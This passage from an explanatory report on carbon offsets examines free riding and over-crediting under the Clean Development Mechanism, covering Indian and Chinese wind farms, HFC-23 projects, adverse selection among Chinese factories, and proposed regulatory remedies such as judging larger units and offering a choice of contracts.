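Calel and colleagues repeated the analysis under many different assumptions. Replacing the substations with power plants or cities as the points where farms join the grid gave between 23 and 30 million credits for obvious free riders. Adding small random errors to the data tended to lower the count, which suggests that ordinary measurement error had not inflated it. Stricter comparisons made more difference:

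| Comparison | Registered farms classed as obvious free riders | Their credits |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 54% | 27.0 million |
| Two less attractive farms needed instead of one | 31% | 14.4 million |
| Farms in the same district and year | 30% | 12.8 million |
| Farms in the same village and year | 13% | 4.2 million |
| Farms of almost the same size | 10% | 2.5 million |
| Only the part of each farm that would have been built without credits, at the lowest estimate | 54% | 8.3 million |

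Some of these falls are unavoidable. Many villages, for example, have no pair of farms to compare. But the result for farms of almost the same size shows that most of the original classifications depended on the registered farm being larger. Calel and colleagues find this reassuring, because size is the only one of the three features they could observe directly. It also means the 52 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that larger farms are more profitable.

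Their own cost figures suggest that the advantage of size can be modest. They put the fixed cost of a wind farm at about 20 million rupees, and Purohit and Michaelowa give an industry average total cost of 50 million rupees per megawatt. If each megawatt costs 50 million rupees on top of the fixed cost, the farm at Jangi would cost only about 5 percent less per megawatt than the one at Surajbari, despite being twelve times as large. A 40-megawatt farm would cost only 1 percent less per megawatt than a 20-megawatt farm. A larger farm still earns a larger total profit, but a fairly small hidden cost could cancel its advantage in percentage returns.

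The last row of the table allows for the possibility that the developer of a 10-megawatt farm might have built 8 megawatts without credits, in which case only those 8 megawatts are non-additional. Calel and colleagues counted each obvious free rider only up to the size of the next largest comparable farm without credits. That leaves 8.3 million credits, or about 16 percent of the total. They consider this far too cautious, because larger wind farms are generally cheaper per megawatt, but the figure is still a useful lower bound for anyone who doubts that assumption.

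### Hidden costs and scarce capital

A registered farm might also have had costs that don't appear in the data, such as those caused by difficult local politics. If its developer chose a large, windy site to make up for them, the method would wrongly class it as an obvious free rider. Calel and colleagues tested this by requiring the comparison farm to be worse by a wider margin. When it had to be at least 1.2 times as far from the grid, with size and wind lower by the same factor, the number of credits going to obvious free riders fell from 27 million to 16 million. Even when it had to be twice as far away, with half the size and half the wind, more than 5 million remained.

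One hidden difference between farms is the price of the electricity. Purohit and Michaelowa report that many Indian companies built wind turbines to replace power they bought from the grid. Grid power cost industrial users about €0.09 per kilowatt-hour, while wind power cost €0.07 at the best sites. A factory might therefore build a small farm on a mediocre site for its own use, while a larger farm selling to the grid at a lower tariff still needed credits. It would then be wrong to assume that farms in the same state and year earn the same price. The error could go in either direction, because some applicants for credits were also replacing expensive power. The vehicle maker Bajaj Auto told shareholders that its wind investment hedged its power costs and would return more than 28 percent a year. The Board rejected its two projects mainly because of that statement.

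Developers might also have lacked capital. A large farm can be a good investment and still go unbuilt if nobody will lend the developer enough money, and the prospect of credits could persuade a bank to lend. Calel and colleagues reply that borrowing costs varied little. Among 227 CDM applications that stated an interest rate, the average was 11.9 percent, and nearly three quarters were within a percentage point of the average for their state and year. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because all of these developers had applied for credits and nobody knows what rates the others paid. To compare registered farms with the rest, Calel and colleagues could only check whether each farm's village had a bank branch, which was true for 49 percent of registered farms and 45 percent of the others.

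Purohit and Michaelowa's remark that capital was abundant is better evidence, since they wrote it while developers were building these farms. The diplomatic cables also indicate that developers had to arrange their loans before applying to the CDM, although a bank could have counted on the credits when it agreed to lend. When Calel and colleagues looked only at developers with at least one earlier CDM wind farm, 34 percent of registered farms were still obvious free riders.

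### Whether credits helped the whole industry grow

The CDM might have indirectly helped even the farms built without credits, which the method treats as proof that developers could do without them. Local workers could have gained skills on a registered farm, or officials could have learned from it how to issue permits, making the next farm easier to build. To test for this, Calel and colleagues compared each registered farm only with farms finished in the previous 12 months, which it could not have helped. The share of obvious free riders stayed at 54 percent.

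A developer could also have spent the income from one farm's credits on an uncredited farm. Excluding every uncredited farm whose developer had already received CDM support lowered the share to 44 percent, with 22.5 million credits.

Calel and colleagues could not rule out a broader effect. Without the CDM, India might have had fewer turbine factories and experienced engineers, and developers might have built fewer farms of every kind. They point out that this would not make an obvious free rider additional, because the industry already existed when its developer was deciding whether to build, and the farm would have gone ahead without its own credits. Still, the CDM as a whole could have cut emissions by more than the credits suggest. To make up for the free riders, each credit from the other registered farms would have to represent an average cut of 2.12 tonnes instead of one, even if all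 those farms were additional. The CDM would then have to be indirectly responsible for half of India's wind capacity outside the scheme. Calel and colleagues found little sign of such a large effect, but they mainly tested for local and financial links.

### The effect on global emissions

If buyers used all the credits from obvious free riders to exceed their own limits, they emitted about 27 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what seven coal-fired power plants emit in a year. Calel and colleagues also apply the Indian rate of 52 percent to the whole CDM and get 6.1 billion tonnes, but this figure is much less reliable. It includes credits that the CDM was expected to generate by 2030. The published article puts these at 10.65 billion, which would give 5.5 billion tonnes. The 6.1 billion figure seems to come from their 2021 working paper of the same title, which used a forecast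 of 11.8 billion.

Both forecasts are far above the 2.4 billion credits that, according to Romm and colleagues, the CDM had issued. The extrapolation also assumes that Indian wind farms are typical of all CDM projects, but some factories that destroyed waste gases had no reason to do so except to earn credits, so those projects were probably additional.

### What the method needs

In the working paper, Calel and colleagues list three requirements for using the method elsewhere: some people must do the same thing without the reward, the researcher must know which features make one project more attractive than another, and the researcher must have data on those features. Wind farms suit the method unusually well because there are many of them, they all sell the same product, and outsiders can measure the wind.

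The first requirement kept Calel and colleagues from studying China, where they could not identify any wind farms without CDM support. Probst and colleagues review a Chinese study that did include such farms, and it found no significant evidence that farms with CDM funding were less financially viable than those without it. If everyone in an industry takes the reward, the method has no group to compare them with, which could also be a problem with AI developers.

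Regulators could use a version of this test. Calel and colleagues argue that since they could identify so many free riders from a few observable facts, the CDM should have been able to reject them. A regulator has to decide before it knows what else developers will build that year, but comparing projects with farms from the previous 12 months gave almost the same result as the original comparison. The regulator would need to use somewhat older farms, because developers often applied well before their own farms were finished. Developers would also learn what the regulator was looking for, and a company that wanted credits for a 40-megawatt farm could split it into several small applications, each of which would look less attractive than the whole.

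## Laws, subsidies and the incentive to delay them

Calel and colleagues compared Indian wind farms that faced the same taxes and tariffs, so they could take the government's policies as given. But governments can also change their policies in response to credits. A country that can't earn credits for cuts its own laws require or pay for has a reason to delay those laws. The CDM's Board spent years trying to remove this incentive without crediting cuts that would have happened anyway.

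### What the legal tests require

Under Step 1 of the CDM tool, a landfill operator can't earn credits for burning off its methane if the law makes every landfill do so. The UNFCCC rules cover any binding law, even one with another purpose such as reducing local air pollution, but not government plans and targets without legal force.

The CDM Executive Board's first version of the tool included the exception for laws that the authorities systematically fail to enforce. The exception makes sense for a single project, because an operator that obeys a methane law when most others don't has probably reduced emissions. But it also lets a government pass a law and keep the credits, as long as it doesn't enforce the law.

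Voluntary programmes have similar tests, often called "regulatory surplus". Verra's standard excludes projects that any law requires, but in developing countries only systematically enforced laws count. The Climate Action Reserve, which mostly credits North American projects, makes developers sign a statement before each verification that no law required the project. The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative, which rates crediting programmes, gives the exception for unenforced laws a score of 3 on a scale that goes up to at least 5.

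A test done only once, at registration, misses any law passed later. Schneider, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learned from the Kyoto Mechanisms for the Article 6.4 Mechanism*, therefore recommend repeating it at intervals under the CDM's successor. Repeating the test catches more free riders, but it also makes a new law more expensive for the country that passes it, because projects already running there stop earning credits. A later section discusses how AI safety laws can similarly come to require what companies have already pledged.

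### The offsetters' paradox

*Overcoming imperfections* (Morse and He, 2010) calls this problem the "offsetters' paradox". Suppose a group of factories would emit 1,000 tonnes a year under existing policies. A proposed law would lower that to 940 tonnes, and a credited project would lower it to 900 whether or not the law passes. If the law passes and the regulator counts it, the baseline is 940 and the project earns 40 credits. Without the law, the project earns 100. The country therefore earns 60 fewer credits if it passes the law.

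The regulator can remove this cost by ignoring the law and keeping the baseline at 1,000. The project then earns 100 credits with or without the law, so the government has no reason to delay it. But 60 of those credits are not additional, because the law would have achieved those cuts without the project.

Subsidies create the same conflict. The invented wind farm from the section on the CDM tool sells its electricity at €60 per megawatt-hour and has an IRR of 6.4 percent, below the 8 percent benchmark. If the government raises the price to €70, at a cost of €1.1 million a year, the IRR rises to 8.8 percent. The farm then no longer needs credits, and a regulator that counts the new price will reject it. If the government leaves the price at €60, the farm passes the test, and credits worth €1 million a year raise its IRR to 8.6 percent. The country gets the same wind farm either way, but in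 the second case foreign buyers of credits provide the extra money.

### E+ and E- policies

The CDM's rules for baselines required developers to take national policies into account, which would have given governments this reason to delay them. In 2004 the CDM Meth Panel, which advised the Board on technical matters, proposed treating some policies differently. Its *Recommendations by the methodologies panel to the executive board* introduced the labels E+, for policies that favour technologies with higher emissions, and E-, for those that favour technologies with lower emissions. It also proposed two more types for local environmental rules, such as smog laws, that happen to raise or lower greenhouse gas emissions. The panel could not agree on a cut-off date and left two possible dates in brackets.

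The Board kept only the E+ and E- types and gave each its own date. The final version, in the CDM Executive Board's *Clarifications on the consideration of national and/or sectoral policies and circumstances*, works like this:

| Type | Example | Cut-off date | Treatment of later policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| E+ | A subsidy for coal power | 11 December 1997, when countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol | The baseline must leave them out |
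| E- | A subsidy for wind power | 11 November 2001, when countries adopted the CDM's detailed rules | The baseline may leave them out |

The E+ rule stops a country from subsidising coal to inflate its baselines and earn more credits, while the E- rule lets it subsidise wind without losing credits. The E- rule is optional, but a developer will normally use it whenever it helps. The owner of the invented wind farm would calculate the IRR with the old price of €60, get 6.4 percent, and pass the test. Investors would actually receive €70 and build the farm anyway.

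Cames and colleagues point out that the rules left some bad incentives in place. A coal subsidy from before 1997 stayed in the baseline, so a country still had a reason to keep it. The E- rule was also likely to produce too many credits, because ignoring E- policies gives credit for their effects. Counting the policies instead would discourage governments from adopting them, and Cames and colleagues could see no way to avoid both problems.

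It was also unclear how far the rules applied to the additionality tests, because the Board had written them for baselines. From version 5 of the additionality tool, a footnote applied the same rules to subsidies in the investment test. The CDM Executive Board's 2010 draft *Guidelines on the treatment of national and sectoral policies* would have extended them to the legal test as well. Validators would have ignored any law that was part of an E- policy introduced after November 2001. A landfill operator could have earned credits for obeying a methane law passed in 2005, so the legal test would have had almost no effect for recent climate laws.

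A regulator that wants to leave a policy out of an additionality test has to work out what would happen without it. This is easy for a one-off grant to a wind farm but much harder for a feed-in tariff, a fixed price that the government guarantees for renewable power. The CDM Executive Board's 2010 working paper *The application of E+/E- policies in the assessment of additionality* explained that the size of that subsidy depends on the future cost of power from fossil fuels. A building code that requires insulation contains no subsidy to subtract, but it changes the costs of both the project and its alternatives. Cames and colleagues add that if the Board applied the E- rule only to subsidies it could measure, it would treat countries unequally, because a country with feed-in tariffs would keep its credits more easily than one that had adopted an emissions trading scheme.

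How much governments respond to the incentive probably depends on what else they gain from a policy. Wind power brings jobs, cleaner air and energy security, so few governments would give it up just to earn credits. For that reason Spalding-Fecher, a co-author of the Cames report, argued in 2013 that the Board should count all E- policies. He thought that in many countries and sectors the risk of delayed laws was smaller than people had assumed, and that the risk of issuing too many credits was substantial. The argument is weakest for policies that only cut greenhouse gases, such as a law against releasing an industrial waste gas.

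### The seven-year compromise

Carbon Market Watch's *Summary of the 73th CDM Executive Board Meeting* (2013) describes a compromise the Board attempted in May 2013. Developers could ignore an E- policy for the first seven years after it took effect, but would then have to count it. Governments could therefore introduce subsidies without immediately losing credits, though the subsidies would eventually become part of business as usual.

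The Board asked its secretariat to write the detailed rules. The secretariat proposed leaving the subsidy out of a project's income only for years within the seven-year period, which meant that identical projects could get different results depending on when they opened. In the invented wind farm example, the price rises from €60 to €70, and we can ignore construction time. If the farm opens on the day the price rises, its owner can use the old price for seven years and must use the new one for the remaining thirteen. The IRR is 7.6 percent, so the farm passes. If an identical farm opens five years later, its owner can use the old price for only two years, so the IRR is 8.4 percent and the farm fails.

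The Project Developer Forum (2013), which represented companies that earned money from credits, strongly objected to a seven-year limit. It argued that the limit itself created a bad incentive, because a government could end or replace a policy after seven years to keep its projects eligible. Policies also tend to start slowly. Chile's renewable energy law dated from 2008, but its targets rose gradually from 2010 to 2024, so the seven years could run out before the law had much effect. The limit would also favour cheap equipment that companies could install quickly over power plants that take two to five years to build. It would favour subsidies paid up front, which poor countries can least afford, over support spread across decades.

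The developers wanted to keep the existing rule, with all its free riders, and had an obvious interest in it, since it gave them more credits. But the point about replacing policies is a good one, because any fixed period requires someone to decide whether a policy is new or an old one under another name.

In July 2013 the Board sent the draft back. According to the CDM Executive Board's *EB 74 Summary* (2013), it wanted the approach to be voluntary and to apply equally to baselines and additionality. It also asked for an analysis of when the seven years should start. The secretariat presented several options in September. In a second letter, the Project Developer Forum asked the Board to start the seven-year period no earlier than January 2014, even for older policies. This would have let developers ignore every E- policy adopted since 2001 until the end of 2020.

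Cames and colleagues reported that the Board had still not agreed on a revision by March 2016. The seven-year approach would have required a new version of the additionality tool, but in February 2026 the UNFCCC website still listed version 7, from 2012, as current. The disagreements over dates and coverage explain part of the delay. The price of credits had also crashed by then, so fewer people probably had a reason to press for a decision.

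### The dispute over Chinese wind power

The best-known dispute over these rules concerned China, where the government set the price, or tariff, for wind power. By the end of 2009, 32 percent of the country's wind capacity had registered with the CDM. As the Board collected more applications, it noticed that tariffs in some provinces had fallen. Lex de Jonge, a former head of the Board, said it was unclear whether China had lowered them to obtain credits or for some other reason, according to *Lessons from controversy (1)* by He and Morse.

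If China had done this, the developers might still have told the truth, because they may have needed credits at the tariff the government had set. The free rider would be the government, which would otherwise have paid for the wind farms itself. The investment test can't detect this because it takes the price of electricity as given. An assessor would have to estimate what price the government would have set if the CDM had never existed.

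The Board asked for clarifications in mid-2009, then rejected ten Chinese wind projects just before the Copenhagen climate summit in December. It rejected six more at a meeting in 2010. (He and Morse's article also gives a total of 14, which doesn't match.) Murray's *CDM crackdown continues as board rejects fresh Chinese wind projects* reports that the Board approved 32 Chinese wind farms when it rejected the six.

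The industry reacted angrily. In Evwind's *CDM Executive Board turns against renewable energy development*, Steve Sawyer of the Global Wind Energy Council said that tariffs had been stable or rising since 2006 and that nobody had substantiated the accusation. Henry Derwent of the International Emissions Trading Association complained that developers could not answer a concern "based on a rule that does not exist". The association also thought the Board should have raised the matter with the Chinese government, since developers did not set the tariffs. Chinese experts at Copenhagen accused the Board of prejudice.

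Derwent had a point about the rule. The 2010 working paper on E+ and E- policies, submitted to the same meeting at which the Board rejected the six projects, still left the Board to decide whether special tariffs for renewable energy counted as E+ or E- policies at all. If the Board had classed Chinese wind tariffs as E- policies, developers could have ignored the subsidy, and nearly every wind farm in China would have passed. If it had classed a tariff reduction as an E+ policy, developers would have had to ignore it, and many would have failed.

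Draft guidelines from later in 2010 classed a rise in a renewable tariff as an E- policy and a cut as an E+ policy. After a rise, a developer could estimate what the tariff would be if the policy of November 2001 were still in force, and after a cut, it had to make the same estimate using the policy of December 1997. The draft had no rule for a tariff that a government had raised in one year and cut in another. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Fresh food for thought needed to control additionality related to national policies*, "diverging views" among Board members had prevented any substantial guidance.

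Morse and He looked for evidence of manipulation in all Chinese wind projects registered by late 2009. Tariffs had not fallen dramatically. CDM wind farms received an average of 0.54 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about one and a half times the average price power plants received in 2008. Total government subsidies for wind rose from 314 million yuan in 2005 to 2.38 billion in 2008. They concluded that the evidence did not suggest manipulation, but also that it was "nearly impossible to know".

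The second conclusion is the stronger one. Rising total subsidies don't rule out manipulation, because the total would have risen with the number of wind farms even if the government had cut the subsidy for each. Stable tariffs don't rule it out either, since China might have raised them had there been no CDM. Falling tariffs would not prove manipulation, because there were other reasons for low prices. In China's five rounds of bidding for wind projects, state-owned companies sometimes bid below market prices to win projects and meet their renewable energy quotas, and these bids influenced the regional tariffs. Cames and colleagues cite a later econometric study by Liu (2014) that again raised the possibility of manipulation.

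The government's control over the result is easier to show. Morse and He calculated that an average tariff increase of 11.35 percent would have made Chinese wind farms non-additional. The invented farm crosses the 8 percent benchmark with almost the same increase, about 11 percent. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, set wind tariffs to cover costs plus a "reasonable return", but did not publish what it considered reasonable. An investment test on a Chinese wind farm therefore mostly measured the return the agency chose to allow. The dispute led to a requirement that validators compare each new tariff with the highest earlier ones, but Morse and He thought this ineffective because the industry and the pricing policy had both changed since 2005.

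Many of the wind farms probably didn't need credits, whatever the government intended. Huenteler and Chan (2016), in *The Additionality of Carbon Offsets in the Chinese Wind Sector*, found that 80 percent of the wind projects built in China from 2007 to 2012 had CDM finance. More than half of the funded projects closely matched projects without it. They concluded that a large fraction of the credited farms would have gone ahead anyway. They could not estimate how much the money had helped the industry as a whole, but thought the effect was plausibly large.

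### HFC-23: clearly additional, and still a problem

HFC-23 is a waste gas from factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. In the UN's accounting at the time, each tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can incinerate the gas at little cost but earn nothing by doing so, so most will release it if no law requires them to destroy it. Projects to destroy HFC-23 were therefore among the most clearly additional in the CDM, and Cames and colleagues judged them likely to be additional as long as no policy promoted or required its destruction.

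Projects that destroyed HFC-23 were very profitable. Of the 8,218 CDM projects that received credits, only 19 destroyed HFC-23, but according to Schneider, Jung and colleagues, these 19 received nearly a quarter of the 2.3 billion credits issued by October 2022. Wara (2007) estimated in *Is the global carbon market working?* that HFC-23 credits would be worth €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant they made.

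A hypothetical factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, along with 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, or 3 percent of the refrigerant's weight. Destroying the HFC-23 earns 3.5 million credits, worth €35 million at €10 each. If the refrigerant sells for €1.50 a kilogram, sales bring in only €15 million, so the owner might profit even from making refrigerant that nobody wants. The owner could adjust the process to cut waste to 1.5 percent, but would then lose €17.5 million a year in credits.

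The Board had foreseen some of this and allowed only factories with an operating history from the early 2000s to take part, so nobody could build a new one just for the credits. It also limited the amount of refrigerant for which a factory could claim credits, and the creditable waste to 3 percent of that amount. But a factory below its limits could still earn more by producing more waste, and one at its limits had no reason to produce less.

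Lambert Schneider, who had reviewed the 93 project files for WWF, examined the factories' monitoring data in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011). He found that some factories had generated less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it, and more once they could again. Schneider and Kollmuss's *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015) reports similar evidence from Joint Implementation projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another potent gas. All of them increased their waste to unprecedented levels once the extra waste could earn credits.

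So the projects were additional but over-credited. If the invented factory would have produced only 200 tonnes of HFC-23 without the scheme, it earns credits for 300 tonnes while reducing emissions by 200. The other 100 tonnes account for 1.17 million credits a year that represent no reduction. Testing whether the factory would have bought an incinerator without the scheme can't reveal this, because it plainly wouldn't have, so the regulator has to ask how much gas the factory would have produced.

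Governments also had an incentive to leave HFC-23 unregulated. A law requiring factories to destroy the gas could have ended the credits, and China's government took 65 percent of the income from them. The E- rule was meant to solve this by letting developers ignore such a law, but buyers would then have paid for destruction that the law already required. Cames and colleagues thought delay was a more serious danger with HFC-23 than with wind power, because destroying the gas brings a country few other benefits. They recommended paying for its destruction through aid or climate finance, or letting countries count it towards their own targets, so that nobody could use it to offset other emissions.

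The rules did become stricter. In 2011 the Board lowered the ceiling on creditable waste from 3 percent to 1 percent, which would have cut the hypothetical factory's yearly credit income to about €12 million. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its trading system from May 2013. In 2016 countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which requires its members to destroy the gas as far as practicable from 2020. India also ordered its factories to destroy the gas in 2016, and China banned its release in 2021.

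Both countries regulated the gas only after the credits had lost most of their value, as one would expect if the credits had delayed the laws, but the timing doesn't prove that they did. China waited eight years after the European market closed, although it paid factories to destroy some of the gas in the meantime. Its government may have been slow to regulate for reasons unrelated to the credits. The evidence that factories produced more waste is stronger, because researchers could compare the same factories before and after the rules changed.

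## Chinese factories: how hidden information draws in the wrong projects

The owners of HFC-23 factories changed their behaviour once they could earn credits. Credits can also go to the wrong projects even if nobody changes their behaviour, because developers know their own plans, the regulator doesn't, and applying is voluntary. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts those who gain most from it and change least. A study of Chinese manufacturers suggests that the CDM attracted firms that were about to expand, and that their emissions then rose by about half.

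### Why free riders have more reason to apply

Suppose a credit sells for €10. For a free rider, the whole €10 is profit. If an additional project costs an extra €8 a tonne, its developer keeps only €2.

Applying also costs money, say €2 a tonne for consultants and validators, whether or not the project passes. The regulator has only a noisy signal of which projects need credits, such as the forecasts in the application. Suppose its test passes 80 percent of additional projects and 40 percent of free riders. The expected gains per tonne are:

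- **Additional project:** 0.8 × €2 − €2 = −€0.40
- **Free rider:** 0.4 × €10 − €2 = €2.00

The free rider applies and the additional developer doesn't, even though the test is twice as likely to approve the additional project. A developer whose additional project had an extra cost of €6 would still apply, but with an expected gain of only €1.20.

### What a test can do with a poor pool

Now suppose 1,000 developers apply and 30 percent of their projects are additional. The same test passes 240 of the 300 additional projects and 280 of the 700 free riders. Only 240 of the 520 approved projects, or 46 percent, are additional, even though the test rejects most of the free riders.

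In general, let a be the additional share of applicants, p the share of additional projects that pass, and q the share of free riders that pass. The additional share of approved projects is then:

ap / (ap + (1 − a)q)

The table shows how this share changes with the pool and the test:

| Additional share of applicants | Test passes 80% of additional projects, 40% of free riders | Test passes 80% and 20% | Test passes 60% and 20% |
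|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 25% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 75% |

When few applicants are additional, a test has to reject almost all the free riders to keep them from making up a large share of approvals. If 30 percent of applicants are additional and the test passes 80 percent of those, it must pass fewer than 4 percent of the free riders for 90 percent of approved projects to be additional. The pool can also get worse. If half of the developers with additional projects decide that applying isn't worth the cost, the original test approves 120 additional projects and 280 free riders, and the additional share of approved projects falls from 46 to 30 percent.

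Buyers who care about quality can drive out more good projects. Suppose a company would pay €20 for a credit that certainly represented a real tonne. If only 46 percent of credits do, it will pay about €9, and additional projects that cost more than that per credit will leave the market. Average quality then falls, and the price falls again. Manshadi, Monachou and Morgenstern (2026), in *Offsetting Carbon with Lemons*, model the voluntary market along these lines and find that trade collapses if certification is noisy enough. Trade may continue if some buyers also value benefits they can observe, such as local jobs, but most credits are then low quality. Companies that buy credits only to meet a legal limit don't mind if the credits don't represent real tonnes, so the price in those markets is a weaker sign of low quality.

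### What happened to the factories' emissions

Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, studied Chinese manufacturers that sold CDM credits. Most of the projects captured waste heat or gas, made equipment more efficient, or switched fuels. One coking plant in Qian'an, for example, installed a system to recover waste heat. The researchers linked the CDM's project records to administrative data on firms' fuel use, emissions and output. They compared firms that had registered projects with similar firms that had none, and looked separately at firms whose applications had failed.

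Applicants had forecast that their emissions would fall by 20 percent. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, reports that emissions at the registered firms rose by 49 percent over four years. Their emissions per unit of output stayed flat, so they emitted more because they produced more. Earlier studies of offsets had mostly found smaller cuts than developers claimed, not an increase.

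Emissions at the rejected firms rose by 25 percent. These firms had no credits to sell, so their growth suggests that expanding firms were more likely to apply. This makes sense because a machine that saves fuel is worth more to a factory that plans to use it more.

The comparison alone can't show how much of the growth the projects caused. To estimate this, Chen and colleagues modelled how firms decide to invest and how the Board decides which projects to approve. They attribute 35 of the 49 percentage points to selection, meaning the registered firms would have grown faster than similar firms anyway. The other 14 come from the projects, because more efficient equipment made it worthwhile to produce more.

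In an illustrative case, a factory emits 100,000 tonnes a year, and similar factories stay at that level. Its emissions would grow to 135,000 tonnes without the project and 149,000 with it. If the owner installs the equipment only because of the credits, the project is additional, yet it raises emissions by 14,000 tonnes. If the factory also earns 20,000 credits, the buyers emit another 20,000 tonnes, and global emissions end up 34,000 tonnes higher. If the owner would have installed the equipment anyway, the credits add only the buyers' 20,000 tonnes, so this free rider does less damage than the additional project.

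The split between selection and growth is less certain than the 49 percent figure because it depends on the model. Emissions per unit of output also stayed flat, which is odd because the equipment was supposed to save fuel. The researchers say firms became more efficient and used the gain to expand. But if the equipment saved little fuel, the projects probably caused less of the growth, and selection explains more of it. The effect on global emissions would also be smaller if the CDM firms took orders from other factories, because those factories' emissions would then have fallen.

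According to VoxDev, the trade gained Chinese firms an estimated $7 a ton and European buyers $14, but caused $89 a ton in climate damage. The net loss was about $65 billion. The size of that loss depends on how one values climate damage, but the gains would cover the damage only if it were less than a quarter of the estimate.

Liu and Martin (2016) looked for a different kind of selection in India. They identified the manufacturers behind more than 600 CDM projects and checked whether these firms' emissions had been falling before they applied. After allowing for size and industry, they found no evidence that applicants were more likely to have falling emissions. This is compatible with the Chinese result, because a firm's plans to expand may not show up in its past emissions. A regulator that looked only at past trends could easily miss those plans.

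### Judging larger units

Limiting how many credits buyers may use lowers the price of credits, and additional projects leave first because they have costs to cover. Bushnell (2010), in *The Economics of Carbon Offsets*, argues that a limit therefore helps less than people expect, since the projects that remain would be those whose true baselines were lowest. Discounting credits, which a later section covers, can have a similar effect.

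van Benthem and Kerr (2011), in *Bigger is Better*, suggest judging larger units instead. Their model concerns landowners who might clear their forest. Each owner knows how much clearing a plot would earn, but the regulator can only estimate it. If the regulator wrongly thinks an owner would clear a plot, it pays for forest that was never in danger. If it wrongly thinks the plot is safe, it offers nothing for keeping the trees, and the owner may clear them.

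When one owner or regional government controls 100 plots and must enter all of them or none, many of these errors cancel out. The owner also can't enter only the plots where the regulator was too generous. In a simulation with one-hectare plots and a payment of 0.50 per credited hectare, the results were:

| Plots judged together | Share of credits that are empty | Hectares saved per 100 | Average cost per hectare saved |
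|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5.3 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 27% | 6.6 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2% | 9.0 | 0.51 |

A regulator with perfect information would save 9.2 hectares at a cost of 0.50 each, so judging 100 plots together comes close to the ideal. But the simulation assumes that the regulator's errors on different plots are independent. If the regulator overestimates the danger to every plot in a region, for instance because it expects a road that nobody builds, adding more plots won't help.

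The main drawback of this remedy is that a whole region may refuse to take part. Suppose 84 of a region's 100 hectares would stay forested without payment, and a payment of €500 per hectare would save 9 more, with the region losing €2,000 in farming profits. With the correct baseline of 84, the region receives €4,500 and joins. If the regulator sets the baseline at 88, the region receives €2,500 and still joins. At 90 it would receive only €1,500, so it refuses, and all 9 hectares are lost. A regional government also needs enough authority over local landowners to deliver what it promised.

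For factories, a larger unit could be a whole company or industry. A VoxDev article by the Chinese study's researchers goes further and recommends a system that covers all sources and regulates their emissions instead of their technology. Firms could then no longer choose whether to take part. This would be politically difficult because offsets exist largely to reach countries and industries that won't accept a binding limit.

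### Offering a choice of contracts

Mason and Plantinga (2013) propose a way to get landowners to reveal, through their choice of contract, how much forest they would have kept anyway. The government would offer several contracts, each with a payment per hectare of forest and a fixed fee that the landowner pays the government. Owners who would have kept most of their forest prefer a high payment with a high fee, while the others prefer a low payment with a low fee.

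Here is an invented example with two owners, who have 100 hectares each. Without payment, the first would keep 80 hectares of forest and the second would keep 20. Keeping x hectares more costs either of them 5x² euros. The table shows how much forest each would keep under two contracts, and the gain or loss after all costs:

| Contract | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| €100 per hectare, €5,400 fee | Keeps 90 hectares, gains €3,100 | Keeps 30 hectares, loses €2,900 |
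| €50 per hectare, €1,100 fee | Keeps 85 hectares, gains €3,025 | Keeps 25 hectares, gains €25 |

The first owner picks the first contract and the second owner picks the second. Together they keep 15 extra hectares, and the government pays €3,750 after fees, or €250 per extra hectare. A uniform payment of €75 per hectare would also keep 15 extra hectares but cost €8,625, or €575 for each. In an earlier version of their paper, Mason and Plantinga (2011) estimated that such contracts could add 50 million acres of forest for about $4 billion a year, or $80 an acre, less than a uniform subsidy.

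The government still overpays the first owner, who receives €3,600 after the fee for a change that costs €500. Without that margin, the owner would choose the other contract. The second owner saves only 5 hectares, although saving a few more would be cheap. To set the fees, the government also has to know roughly how costs vary among owners, even if it doesn't know each owner's costs. The method suits forests because owners can choose how much land to keep. A factory either installs a boiler or doesn't, so the government has much less to vary between contracts.

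Other proposals are meant to improve the regulator's information. Manshadi and colleagues would tie a certifier's income to the market value of the credits instead of their number, so that the certifier gains more from being accurate. This works only if buyers pay more for good credits, and companies under a legal cap have little reason to. Bushnell suggests accepting some applicants at random and using the rest as a control group. The regulator could then measure how much the accepted group had cut emissions on average, but it could not tell which members were free riders. It would also have to turn away some projects that were additional.

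### Whether some free riding is tolerable

Salzman and Weisbach object that people hold offsets to a standard few other subsidies have to meet. From 1962 an American tax credit paid businesses 7 percent of what they spent on equipment, including equipment they would have bought anyway. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed paying only for investment above a firm's past average, but even that seemed too complicated to be worthwhile. A government can also allow for free riders by making a programme larger. If developers would have built a third of the subsidised homes anyway, it can pay for 150 homes to get 100 extra.

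The same reasoning works for emission cuts if nobody uses the credits as offsets. With 46 percent of projects additional, a government that wants 100 tonnes of real cuts has to buy about 217 credits. At €10 per credit, each real tonne costs about €22, which may still be less than cutting emissions at home.

Van Benthem and Kerr show that using the credits as offsets changes the result. Suppose rich countries have agreed to cut 1,000 tonnes at home, and they buy 100 credits, of which 46 are real. If a fund buys the credits and cancels them, total cuts are 1,046 tonnes. If companies use them as offsets, they cut only 900 tonnes at home, for a total of 946. To match the fund, the countries would have to raise their own target to 1,100 tonnes. Bushnell considers this kind of adjustment politically difficult, and it also requires a good estimate of how many credits won't be real.

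He adds that not all free riding has the same effect on a climate target. Suppose a regulator gives each of two factories a baseline of 1,000 tonnes, and countries set their own caps on the assumption that the pair will emit 2,000. If the factories would emit 900 and 1,100 tonnes, the first sells 100 empty credits and the second stays out. The factories still emit 2,000 tonnes, but the buyers emit 100 more, so the total is 100 tonnes above the plan. If both factories would emit 900, they sell 200 empty credits. The buyers emit 200 tonnes more, but the factories emit 200 less than expected, so the total matches the plan.

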